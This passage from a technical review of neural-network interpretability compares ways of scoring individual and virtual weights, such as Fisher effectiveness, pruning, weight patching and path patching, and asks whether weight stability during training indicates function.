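Another approach is to undo the superposition first, then score the virtual weights between features. In the example, multiplying the weights along each path gives four virtual weights. The weights from x₁ to the first output and from x₂ to the second are 1. The other two are −1 and have no effect because the ReLU turns negative values into zero.

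Ablating the virtual weight from x₁ to the first output changes that output by 0.045 nats per input on average, and ablating the one from x₂ to the second output changes that output by 0.005 nats. Ablating either of the other two changes nothing. One number per virtual weight therefore separates functions that share g, although the rarer function still scores lower. We knew the features in advance here, but in a real network researchers have to find them before they can compute any of these scores.

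The two connections of −1 are interference weights, as large as the useful ones. Olah and colleagues propose two ways to define interference. The first is the difference between a network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have if every feature had its own dimension. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if ablating it makes the loss worse, and interference if ablating it makes no difference or helps.

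These definitions can conflict. If the ideal weight is 1 and the compressed network has 0.8, the connection contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is entirely real under the second. The definitions can also conflict when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the correct signal. Such a connection lowers the loss even if an ideal network would not need it.

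Olah and colleagues first trained the toy model with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. It reproduced some of the patterns that had led them to suspect interference in a real language model. But its real and interference weights were too easy to separate because their sizes did not overlap, although they seem to in real models. So they trained a second toy model to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random matrix with most entries zero and v is a constant. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights covered much of the same range, so size alone could no longer separate them.

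Both definitions are expensive to apply. The first requires training a network with a separate weight for every pair of features, and the second requires ablating every pair. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four cheaper measures:

- the size of the virtual weight
- its average effect on the target feature
- the same effect, with more importance given to strongly active targets
- how often the connection has any effect

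The test counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then checked how well each measure picked out the real weights. The results looked much more promising when measures were scored by the share of the total benefit to the loss that their chosen weights provided, rather than by the share of real weights they included. Missing a real weight matters little if that weight has almost no effect. Because the test treats the effect on the loss as the truth, it can show that a measure that needs less compute is a good substitute for ablation, but not that ablation finds the right circuit.

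### A trained transformer with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies this approach to a small but real transformer. Turner, Wu and Batson trained the model, which has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million weights, on English text and computer code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder with 4,096 features, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

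The virtual weights fall into six families. Four describe how tokens and positions affect features and outputs, both directly and through each attention head. The fifth describes how features affect outputs, and the sixth determines which tokens and positions each head attends to. With 5,120 tokens and positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 possible outputs, the six families make up the 331 million virtual weights. Together with a correction for the transcoder's error, these weights reproduce the original model's output exactly.

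Scoring virtual weights avoids the main problem described in the previous section. Rotating the residual stream changes the stored matrices but not the products that connect one token or feature to another, so a score on those products stays the same.

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight w two scores. Its Fisher effectiveness estimates the KL divergence that ablating it would cause:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)].

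Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the raw scores of all possible next tokens, and p is the list of probabilities the model gives them. Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. It is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight that affects only one output token j, the formula becomes

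½ · w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activation of the weight's source. This is the saliency formula, half the squared weight times its Fisher score, applied to a virtual weight. For weights that lead to a feature, Turner and colleagues calculate how much the feature's value would really change without the weight. A gradient would miss cases where a negative weight keeps a feature switched off.

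The other score is helpfulness, the average rise in loss after ablating the weight. For a weight that affects only token j, it is the average of

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [j is the correct token],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A positive average means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative one means that it makes them worse.

Suppose a source token has a virtual weight of 1 to a plausible next token with a probability of 20%, and a weight of 2 to an implausible one with a probability of 0.001%. Each time the source token occurs, the first weight's effectiveness is ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 nats. The second weight is twice as large, but its effectiveness is only about 0.00002 nats. If the plausible token follows 20% of the time, ablating its weight raises the loss by 0.065 nats on average. If the implausible token never follows, ablating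 its weight lowers the loss by about 0.000009 nats.

Harmful weights can exist only because a model's probabilities are imperfect. If those probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, ablating a weight would raise the average loss by exactly the KL divergence, which is never negative. Effectiveness measures how much a weight matters to the model's own predictions, whereas helpfulness compares those predictions with the data.

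### From "IN" to "utions"

In the main example, the text has reached "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the model correctly predicts that "E" comes next. But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the predictions is therefore harmful.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN", because "utions" is hardly ever plausible in those contexts. Sorting by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other tokens near the top are also plausible continuations in capitals. This is the clearest case so far of an interference weight in a trained transformer. It also doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

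A feature's largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to a Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters, and all of these weights help. Sorting by effectiveness can still leave some interference near the top. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest virtual weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the top helpful ones.

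A third case shows that scores on separate connections leave out how inputs combine. One feature is active mainly at line breaks in repeated blocks of code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. These inputs arrive both directly and through attention, and the two routes nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues found this by plotting the total from one route against the total from the other. The most useful inputs came from whitespace tokens. The weight from line breaks was weakly positive, while other whitespace had the strongest negative weights. Both received similar input through attention, so the feature could activate readily at line breaks but only weakly, if at all, at other whitespace. The researchers used the scores to find the right inputs, but they still had to work out how these combined with attention.

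### What pruning leaves behind

Turner and colleagues then sampled 1,111 virtual weights from the whole model, across the six families, and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. They needed that many tokens because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The least effective weights were neither helpful nor harmful. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness could not separate them. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

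We would expect this pattern from training, which puts strong pressure on harmful weights with large effects but little on those with tiny effects. A high score is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but a moderate score is little help in telling whether the connection is real or interference.

Removing the least effective virtual weights barely raised the loss at first. The intact model had a loss of 3.38 nats, and removing 45% of the virtual weights raised it by about 0.0001, 70% by 0.01 and 85% by 0.07. Pruning by effectiveness worked far better than pruning by size. But removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original transformer had, seriously damaged the model.

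The bigger disappointment is that many helpful weights remain. In a larger random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Counting only those clearly above zero still left tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights to explain in a one-layer model. Helpfulness comes directly from the loss, so a better estimate of each weight's importance would not reduce this number much.

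A less strict standard could accept weights that together provide most of the total helpfulness. Judging from the same sample, the most helpful 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of it, and the top 13.6% provide 99%. These figures assume that the effects of separate weights add up, which they may not. Even 2.43% is about eight million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. Using that many might be worthwhile if every one were easy to interpret.

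Turner and colleagues attribute the problem to the basis. For example, a model that needs many connections between individual tokens might need far fewer between languages or parts of speech. This is plausible, but an importance score cannot provide a better basis. It can only show that a basis is good after someone has found it, because most connections would then be removable.

Parameter decomposition looks for a better basis, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying the components of different layers together also gives virtual weights, which they expect to include interference. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether VPD separates circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

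### What a score on a virtual weight applies to

None of these results show that scoring a model's stored weights finds its circuits. Turner and colleagues scored connections after a transcoder had extracted features from the MLP layer, and ablating one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original matrices. In the pentagon, for example, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, which is always symmetric, so no change to W can remove the connection from feature 1 to feature 2 while keeping the one from feature 2 to feature 1.

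The scores also depend on the data. In larger models, effectiveness takes too much compute to calculate for some families of weights, so Turner and colleagues suggest further work on substitutes that need less, such as target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). Ameisen and colleagues introduced TWERA, which multiplies a virtual weight by a factor that is higher when its two features are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA can differ greatly from the original virtual weights and changes with the data set, so it no longer describes the weights alone.

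The objection also applies to Fisher effectiveness, but some dependence on data is necessary. The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" is useless because the two tokens never occur in that order, and only the text shows this. The resulting circuit therefore describes the network only on that text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, connections that never matter on ordinary text could matter a great deal on those inputs.

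### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Stored weights are a much better guide to a network's circuits when training prevents most sharing of weights between functions. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few nonzero weights discourages a network from spreading a concept over many positions in the residual stream.

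They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

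The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. The first MLP layer computes two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

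The second signal works like the unit h in the example at the start of this section, with one value for each sign. The weights that carry it therefore serve both kinds of quotation mark, and a single score per weight could not separate them. Separating them hardly seems necessary here, because "type of quotation mark" is a natural description of what the weights carry. Sparse training left some sharing, but in a form that a person can understand.

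Harder tasks gave less tidy results. A circuit that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues found the circuits by learning which nodes to keep, and choosing nodes by a gradient-based importance score instead gave much larger circuits. Even the small circuits may not be faithful to the models' own computation. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability, which makes the approach impractical for building large models.

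### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights directly. They asked whether a short rule could state when a weight matters. Their method works as follows:

1. Ablate one weight and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, that describe those places.
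3. Ablate the weight everywhere except where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply.

A rule passes if step 3 recovers at least 75% of the loss, step 4 recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The researchers tested the best rule for each weight on text not used to write it. They used Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights whose best rule passed.

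| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is much larger on the stricter test. The two story models give the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. A conference abstract for the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures come from the single sample and make the dense models look more interpretable than they are.

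Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the advantage of the sparse models seems reliable. The rates may also be too low, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

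Importance scores were useful in the sparse models. About a quarter of the weights whose ablation changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed the strict test, a higher rate than for weights with small effects. The dense models had hardly any single weights with so large an effect, which is consistent with functions being spread over many weights. In that case, a high score for one weight is rarer and harder to interpret.

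Single weights also showed detail that was not visible in activations. In the Python model, one neuron is active mostly on numbers, so its activations would suggest a digit detector. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method produced a separate rule for each. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, for instance, and others for numbers with two or three digits. In the sparse story model, one neuron responds to verbs such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on those verbs, and others lower it on verbs such as "thought".

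However, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A weight that serves two functions can also pass the test. For example, the rule "x₁ or x₂ is active" for the weight g applies to 10% of inputs and restores all the lost performance, while the opposite rule restores none. Many of the study's rules check whether a token belongs to a list, and one list contains "th", "ode" and "b". A rule like that may describe one function or several that share a weight.

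## What happens when the methods are compared directly?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that each tested one method, using their own models and standards. A few researchers have run an importance score and a rival method on the same network, so the results can be compared.

### Grouping subcomponents by Fisher similarity

SPD and VPD split a network's weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents. One mechanism may need several of these, such as one in each of three layers, so researchers have to sort the subcomponents into groups. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested which similarity measure produces the right groups.

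One candidate, Fisher cosine, counts two subcomponents as similar if changing them moves the model's predictions in similar directions. Another, coactivation, uses the causal importances that the decomposition has already learned to measure how often the network needs two subcomponents on the same input. Before running the test, Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation and do at least as well as K-FAC, which also accounts for each layer's inputs.

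The test used 20 published decompositions, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD, of toy networks with one to three layers. The weights of these networks show which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, so the correct groups are known.

Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This takes every pair of subcomponents and counts how often two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together, then corrects for chance:

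ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement).

A perfect match scores 1, and random groupings score 0 on average. Suppose six subcomponents form three true pairs, and a method finds one of them but pairs the other four subcomponents wrongly. Its grouping agrees with the true one on whether two subcomponents belong together in 11 of the 15 possible cases, or 73%. Random pairings would agree on 10.2 on average, so the index is (11 − 10.2)/(15 − 10.2), or about 0.17.

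The table also gives the AUC, which is the probability that a pair from the same mechanism gets a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Similarity measure | ARI | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Randomly shuffled | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |

Fisher cosine did no better than random shuffling, which clearly refutes the prediction. But K-FAC approximates the same Fisher matrix, and its AUC shows that it contains a lot of information about which subcomponents belong together. The grouping step lost much of this information, probably because most pairs come from different mechanisms, so even a small share of false matches can outnumber the true ones. K-FAC's results also depended on the decomposition, with an ARI of 0.80 on the VPD networks but an average of only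 about 0.06 on the SPD ones.

Coactivation had a considerable advantage because it starts with information that a Fisher score lacks. A toy network needs a mechanism exactly when the corresponding feature is active, so subcomponents of the same mechanism should have almost identical causal importances. The test still isn't circular, because the correct groups come from the weights.

The decomposition had also largely separated the functions before the test began. A researcher who scores raw weights has no subcomponents to group and no causal importances to compare. The result is therefore evidence against one way of using Fisher information to group parts, but weaker evidence on whether Fisher scores can pick out important weights.

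The order changed in 27 artificial decompositions that Mayner built with known groups. Fisher cosine had an ARI of 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while coactivation scored about zero. However, the causal importances in these decompositions held no useful information about the groups, since the AUC for coactivation was 0.47. Mayner had decided in advance that an AUC below 0.60 would disqualify coactivation as a baseline, and so doesn't treat this as evidence that Fisher is better. The result still shows that similarity of effects can reveal groups in some settings.

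Fisher cosine can't tell two mechanisms apart if they respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect on the output. In a further set of constructed cases of this kind, coactivation beat it by 0.48 on the ARI. A language model could easily contain such mechanisms. One might raise the probability of "her" after "princess", and another after "businesswoman".

Mayner also tried the measures on the language model with 67 million weights that Braun and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so the test was whether the groups were useful. Mayner sorted the subcomponents into 1,024 groups, used the groups to mask parts of the model, and measured how far its predictions moved, summarized as the area under a curve of KL divergence (smaller is better). The area was 0.011 larger for both K-FAC and Fisher cosine than for coactivation. These differences are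 big, since the area on the validation text averaged only 0.008 across the three main methods. A control that ignored the direction of each subcomponent's effect was 0.007 worse than coactivation, so it did better than either Fisher measure.

The coactivation groups also mattered more for particular behaviours. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the coactivation groups chosen for predicting "her" lowered the word's log-probability by 14.2 nats, compared with 1.8 nats for the K-FAC groups. Switching on only the chosen groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability with coactivation and 0.1% with K-FAC. However, ablating the coactivation groups also did more damage to unrelated text, so they may simply contain more of the model. The pronoun test had only 16 prompts.

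### Moving weights from one model to another

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace weights with those from another model instead of setting them to zero or an average. They use a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model, then run the base model on a prompt. If it behaves more like the tuned model, those weights carry part of what the tuning added.

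The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. Checking whether a model obeys requires a long answer, so Sun and colleagues measured the model's internal activations instead. They averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction to get a direction, v, that represents the instruction. When they added v to the base model's activations, the model followed the instruction more often, which is evidence that the direction matters.

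The score for a component c is

E(c) = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base),

where F is the similarity between the model's activation and v. If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after patching one neuron, that neuron has restored a fifth of the difference.

For comparison, they did activation patching between the same two models, replacing a component's output in the base model with its output in the tuned model on the same prompt. The two methods can score the same component very differently. Suppose tuning changes an early neuron so that it writes a "use capitals" signal, and a later head with unchanged weights carries this signal to where the answer begins. Activation patching gives the head a high score because its output differs between the models, but weight patching gives it a score of zero because its weights are the same in both.

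On the capital-letters task, activation patching tended to rank middle-layer heads and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching tended to rank early-layer neurons highest. The two methods' highest-ranked components overlapped little. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the methods find different stages of one mechanism. In their account, early neurons create the signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text.

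To test this, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and traced backwards to find neurons whose changed weights supplied the input each head relied on. They compared these neurons with the ones that weight patching had found directly. The average overlap was about 0.35 in all three main models, which had 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. For the best-matching head, it was about 0.55. The overlap ranged across tasks from 0.21 to 0.51.

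An overlap of 0.35 is probably far above chance, because these models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but chance is too easy a baseline. The tracing method and the method Sun and colleagues use to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply each weight change by a gradient. Both will therefore tend to select neurons whose weights changed a lot, even if those neurons don't supply the heads in question. A better control would compare the traced neurons with others whose weights changed by the same amount.

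The ablation and restoration tests are stronger evidence. On the capital-letters task, ablating a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model brought back little of it. Ablating the early neurons found by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them brought back much more of the behaviour. These results are what we would expect if the heads carry a signal that the neurons create.

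Part of the contrast may still come from how the experiment treats heads. Sun and colleagues transplanted a head's query and output weights but not its key and value weights, because several heads can share those. This could make heads look less important than they are. Tuning also changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights on average, so a method based on the effects of changed weights will naturally detect more effects in the MLPs.

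The transplants also give some evidence of separation. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons chosen for one of the six tasks, performance usually recovered most on that task. However, they had picked these six because their method found a usable direction for each, which it failed to do for the rest of IFEval.

Exact weight patching is very slow, since every neuron needs its own test. For the 13-billion-weight model, it took about 20 days. A first-order approximation took 28 seconds:

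F_patched − F_base ≈ Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ.

The sum runs over the component's weights, and Δθₚ is the change that tuning made to weight p. This is attribution patching applied to weights. Unlike the Fisher score, it keeps the sign of the gradient and uses the size of the change.

The approximation and the exact method shared 66–68% of their top 20 heads in all three models. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. The approximation is good enough for making a shortlist, but even a score designed to approximate an intervention can give substantially different results from the intervention itself.

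Weight patching also requires the two models to use the same basis. Rotating the tuned model's queries and keys together would leave its output unchanged, but transplanting the queries without the keys would no longer work. This requirement shouldn't matter much for a model and its own fine-tuned version, but it rules out comparing two models trained from scratch.

Sun and colleagues' account of the stages is plausible, and the restoration results support it well for one task. But weight patching shows which weights give the tuned model its extra ability, and these may not be the whole circuit. The base model can already write capital letters, and the weights it uses for that may have barely changed during tuning. If so, weight patching would give them low scores even if the tuned model needed them to follow the instruction.

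### Pruning scores against path patching

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compares pruning with path patching to test whether a low-compute pruning score selects the same attention heads as a causal search.

Their pruning method, FLAP, scores each head from the size of its weights and the activations passing through it. They also designed a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between its inputs on a clean and a corrupted prompt. This tests the broader idea that a score made for compressing a network can also find its circuits, but it doesn't test Fisher information, because neither score uses gradients.

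They first worked with GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and treated the circuits from an automated version of path patching as the correct answer. They measured a circuit's performance by the share of the original logit difference it kept.

When each pruned circuit was allowed to grow until it performed as well as the one from path patching, ordinary FLAP found 87% of the correct heads and contrastive FLAP found 86%. Both methods would have found some of these heads by chance. Ordinary FLAP kept about 55% of all the heads in the model, so a random choice of the same size would have found about 55% of the correct ones. Contrastive FLAP kept only about 32%, so its result is much better evidence that the score tracks the circuit.

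The next table shows smaller pruned circuits for three of the five tasks. Andersen and colleagues chose the circuit sizes by looking for points where removing more heads would make performance drop sharply. The last column gives the share of correct heads that a random set of the same size would contain.

| Task | Method | Heads kept | Performance | Correct heads found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
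| Indirect object | Path patching | 21 | 97% | – | – |
| Indirect object | FLAP | 49 | 94% | 81% | 34% |
| Indirect object | Contrastive FLAP | 22 | 67% | 76% | 15% |
| Greater than | Path patching | 8 | 80% | – | – |
| Greater than | FLAP | 16 | 8% | 38% | 11% |
| Greater than | Contrastive FLAP | 31 | 69% | 88% | 22% |
| Induction | Path patching | 22 | 93% | – | – |
| Induction | FLAP | 9 | 49% | 14% | 6% |
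| Induction | Contrastive FLAP | 45 | 89% | 91% | 31% |

Both scores did better than chance on all three tasks, but neither could replace path patching. On the indirect-object task, contrastive FLAP kept almost the same number of heads as path patching and found three quarters of the correct ones, yet its circuit performed much worse, so the quarter it missed evidently mattered a lot. To match path patching's performance, the pruning methods had to keep many heads that it left out.

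The two scores also miss different kinds of head. Ordinary FLAP often removes heads that respond strongly only when a particular pattern occurs, such as induction heads. A previous-token head behaves nearly the same way on both prompts, so contrastive FLAP gives it a low score even when the circuit depends on it.

Andersen and colleagues therefore combined the heads selected by the two scores and ran path patching only on those, a method they call Accelerated Path Patching. Across GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and two Qwen2.5 models, pruning cut the number of heads to search by an average of 56%, and the full method needed 60–93% less computation than ordinary path patching.

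However, on average across the models and tasks, the accelerated search found only about 64% of the heads in the original circuits, and its circuits had a performance of 70%, compared with 76% for the originals. The loss was larger in some cases, such as the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large, where the search found fewer than half of the heads and performance fell from 93% to 68%. If pruning removes a head that belongs to the circuit, the later search can't bring it back.

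Circuits with low overlap didn't always perform worse. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, ordinary path patching selected 73 heads and the accelerated version selected only 23, but the smaller circuit performed better, at 80% compared with 74%. The reference circuit therefore contained more than the task needed. The pruning scores are still useful for deciding where to search, especially when ordinary path patching would take too much compute to run.

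### Fisher scores against a known circuit

The most obvious test would take a network with a known circuit, rank all its weights by diagonal Fisher, and check whether the circuit's weights rank highest. Nobody appears to have published this test, though several studies come close, each leaving out part of it.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) scores individual weights in LoRA adapters by Fisher information and calls the highest-scoring entries "circuits". Deleting these entries from the adapter of a seven-billion-weight model lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 12.2 percentage points more than deleting random entries did. When entries were ranked by the size of their average gradient instead, the gap was at most 7.8 points. A weight's average gradient is small when its gradients are large but differ in sign, whereas the Fisher score squares the gradients before averaging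 them, so these results suggest that such weights matter. But the paper defines its circuits by the score, so the experiment can't show whether the score finds circuits identified in another way.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives another reason for caution about treating damage from ablation as proof of a circuit. Ablating the highest-ranked individual weights raised the loss more than ablating random ones did in 16 of 18 cases, but the top-ranked weights did not overlap across related versions of a model.

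In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose circuit was known at the level of single weights. They trained a small graph neural network, which passes information between the points of a graph, to find shortest paths. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them towards zero. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that the best solution would need ten parameters, and there were 18,240 connections to search.

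The comparison covered four scores: the size of the weight, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, attribution patching, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. All except the gradient found the ten-parameter circuit. On its own, this circuit did slightly better than the full network, and removing it destroyed the network's ability to find shortest paths.

The weight gradient is the closest of the four to a Fisher score, although it isn't squared. It may have failed because, like a Fisher score, it can be large for a connection that carries the same value on the clean and corrupted inputs.

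But the ranking was different in a second network, which He and colleagues trained on seven graph tasks at once. This network was less sparse and had 99,712 connections in the part they searched. The weight gradient often beat both forms of attribution patching on a measure that combines how necessary and how sufficient a circuit is. Weight size did worst on most tasks, partly because it gives the same circuit for every task. Nobody knew the true circuits in this network, so the weight gradient's scores show that it found weights the tasks needed, but not that it recovered the right mechanism.

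*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) comes closest to testing Fisher information against an independently identified circuit in a language model. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, closes nested brackets. They used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. Removing information about the open brackets from the relevant components lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random information of the same dimension, so the circuit has good support.

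They then calculated a Fisher score for each of the 144 components. The score is half the sum of the diagonal Fisher scores of the component's weights, adjusted for the typical size of the weights in each matrix, which makes it similar to the component's total saliency. At checkpoints throughout training, they compared each component's score with the effect of ablating it.

Changes in the two measures tended to go together, with a median correlation of 0.51 after accounting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost as high for components outside the circuit (0.49) as for those inside it (0.56). When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher score with the typical ablation curve for the whole model instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. The score therefore mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model and gave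 much less information about what any particular component was doing.

A different Fisher score, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to scaling a component's entire output, was much more specific. Its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.98, which isn't very surprising, since ablation scales the same output to zero. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this score, the score based on the weights had almost no remaining association with ablation. In this model, sensitivity to a component's activation was more useful for locating important components than total sensitivity to the weights that produce the activation.

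Adding up the scores of individual components can miss interactions between them. The eight heads in the model's first layer can partly replace one another, so ablating all of them together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the sum of their Fisher scores correlated well with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03).

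## Does a weight's stability show that it has a function?

The scores compared so far come mostly from finished networks. Researchers who can also observe or repeat the training run can use a weight's stability as further evidence. A weight can be stable in three senses. It may hardly move late in training, its gradient may point the same way from batch to batch, or it may reappear after retraining from a different random seed. These properties have separate justifications, and a weight can have one without the others.

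### Weights that stop moving

A weight's stability may indicate that it has a function, because training holds important weights in place. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the gradient pushes the weight back after every disturbance, while a weight that nothing depends on can drift.

But a weight can also be stable because it has no gradient. If a weight feeds a ReLU neuron that is never active, its gradient is zero on every example. The weight has no function, yet it keeps its random starting value for the entire run unless the training algorithm shrinks all weights a little at each step, as many do. Training runs also usually reduce the step size towards the end, which makes every weight look stable.

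A weight's stability is a poor guide to whether it has a function, even among weights that receive gradients. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and plain gradient descent takes steps of size η using batches of B examples. The pull back to the minimum is proportional to h, but each batch also adds noise. If the gradient's variance across examples is s², the weight's variance settles at about ηs²/(2hB). In a model that fits its data well, s² is close to h, because both approximate the Fisher score, so they cancel and the weight's variance is about η/(2B). A weight with a curvature of 100 therefore varies as much as one with a curvature of 1, even though the noise moves it ten times as far at each step.

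The heuristic works better with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. By the same calculation, the high-curvature weight then has a range about a third as wide as the other's, which is a weak signal for a hundredfold difference in curvature.

Weights can also move a long way without changing the function. Suppose the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b starts with a = 2 and b = ½, and is trained on noisy data whose best fit is ab = 1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r is the prediction error times the input. If r² averages 1 and η is 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps. Both weights drift towards 1, so a halves and b doubles, while their product stays close to 1. The network therefore computes almost the same function throughout, and it needs both weights to do so.

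*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) describes a similar process. Noise from sampling examples was enough to make the weights follow a random walk among equally good solutions, while the gradient reversed any movement away from those solutions.

The weights of large networks keep moving too. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training on five image classifiers whose performance had levelled off. Over ten more passes through the data, the length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the weights moved ever further from where they had started. The weights also oscillated in the directions of highest curvature, which are the directions the loss depends on most, so not all of this movement was drift along directions that preserve the network's function.

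### Circuits that outlast their parts

A function might stay in the same place even if individual weights drift. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

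In the 160-million-weight model, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main "successor" head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that role just as another head took it up. The model's performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each step of the indirect-object circuit depended on the kinds of head that should perform it. These measurements stayed high and fairly steady once the circuit had formed, so the algorithm persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. They examined the algorithm closely only for this task and only in Pythia models.

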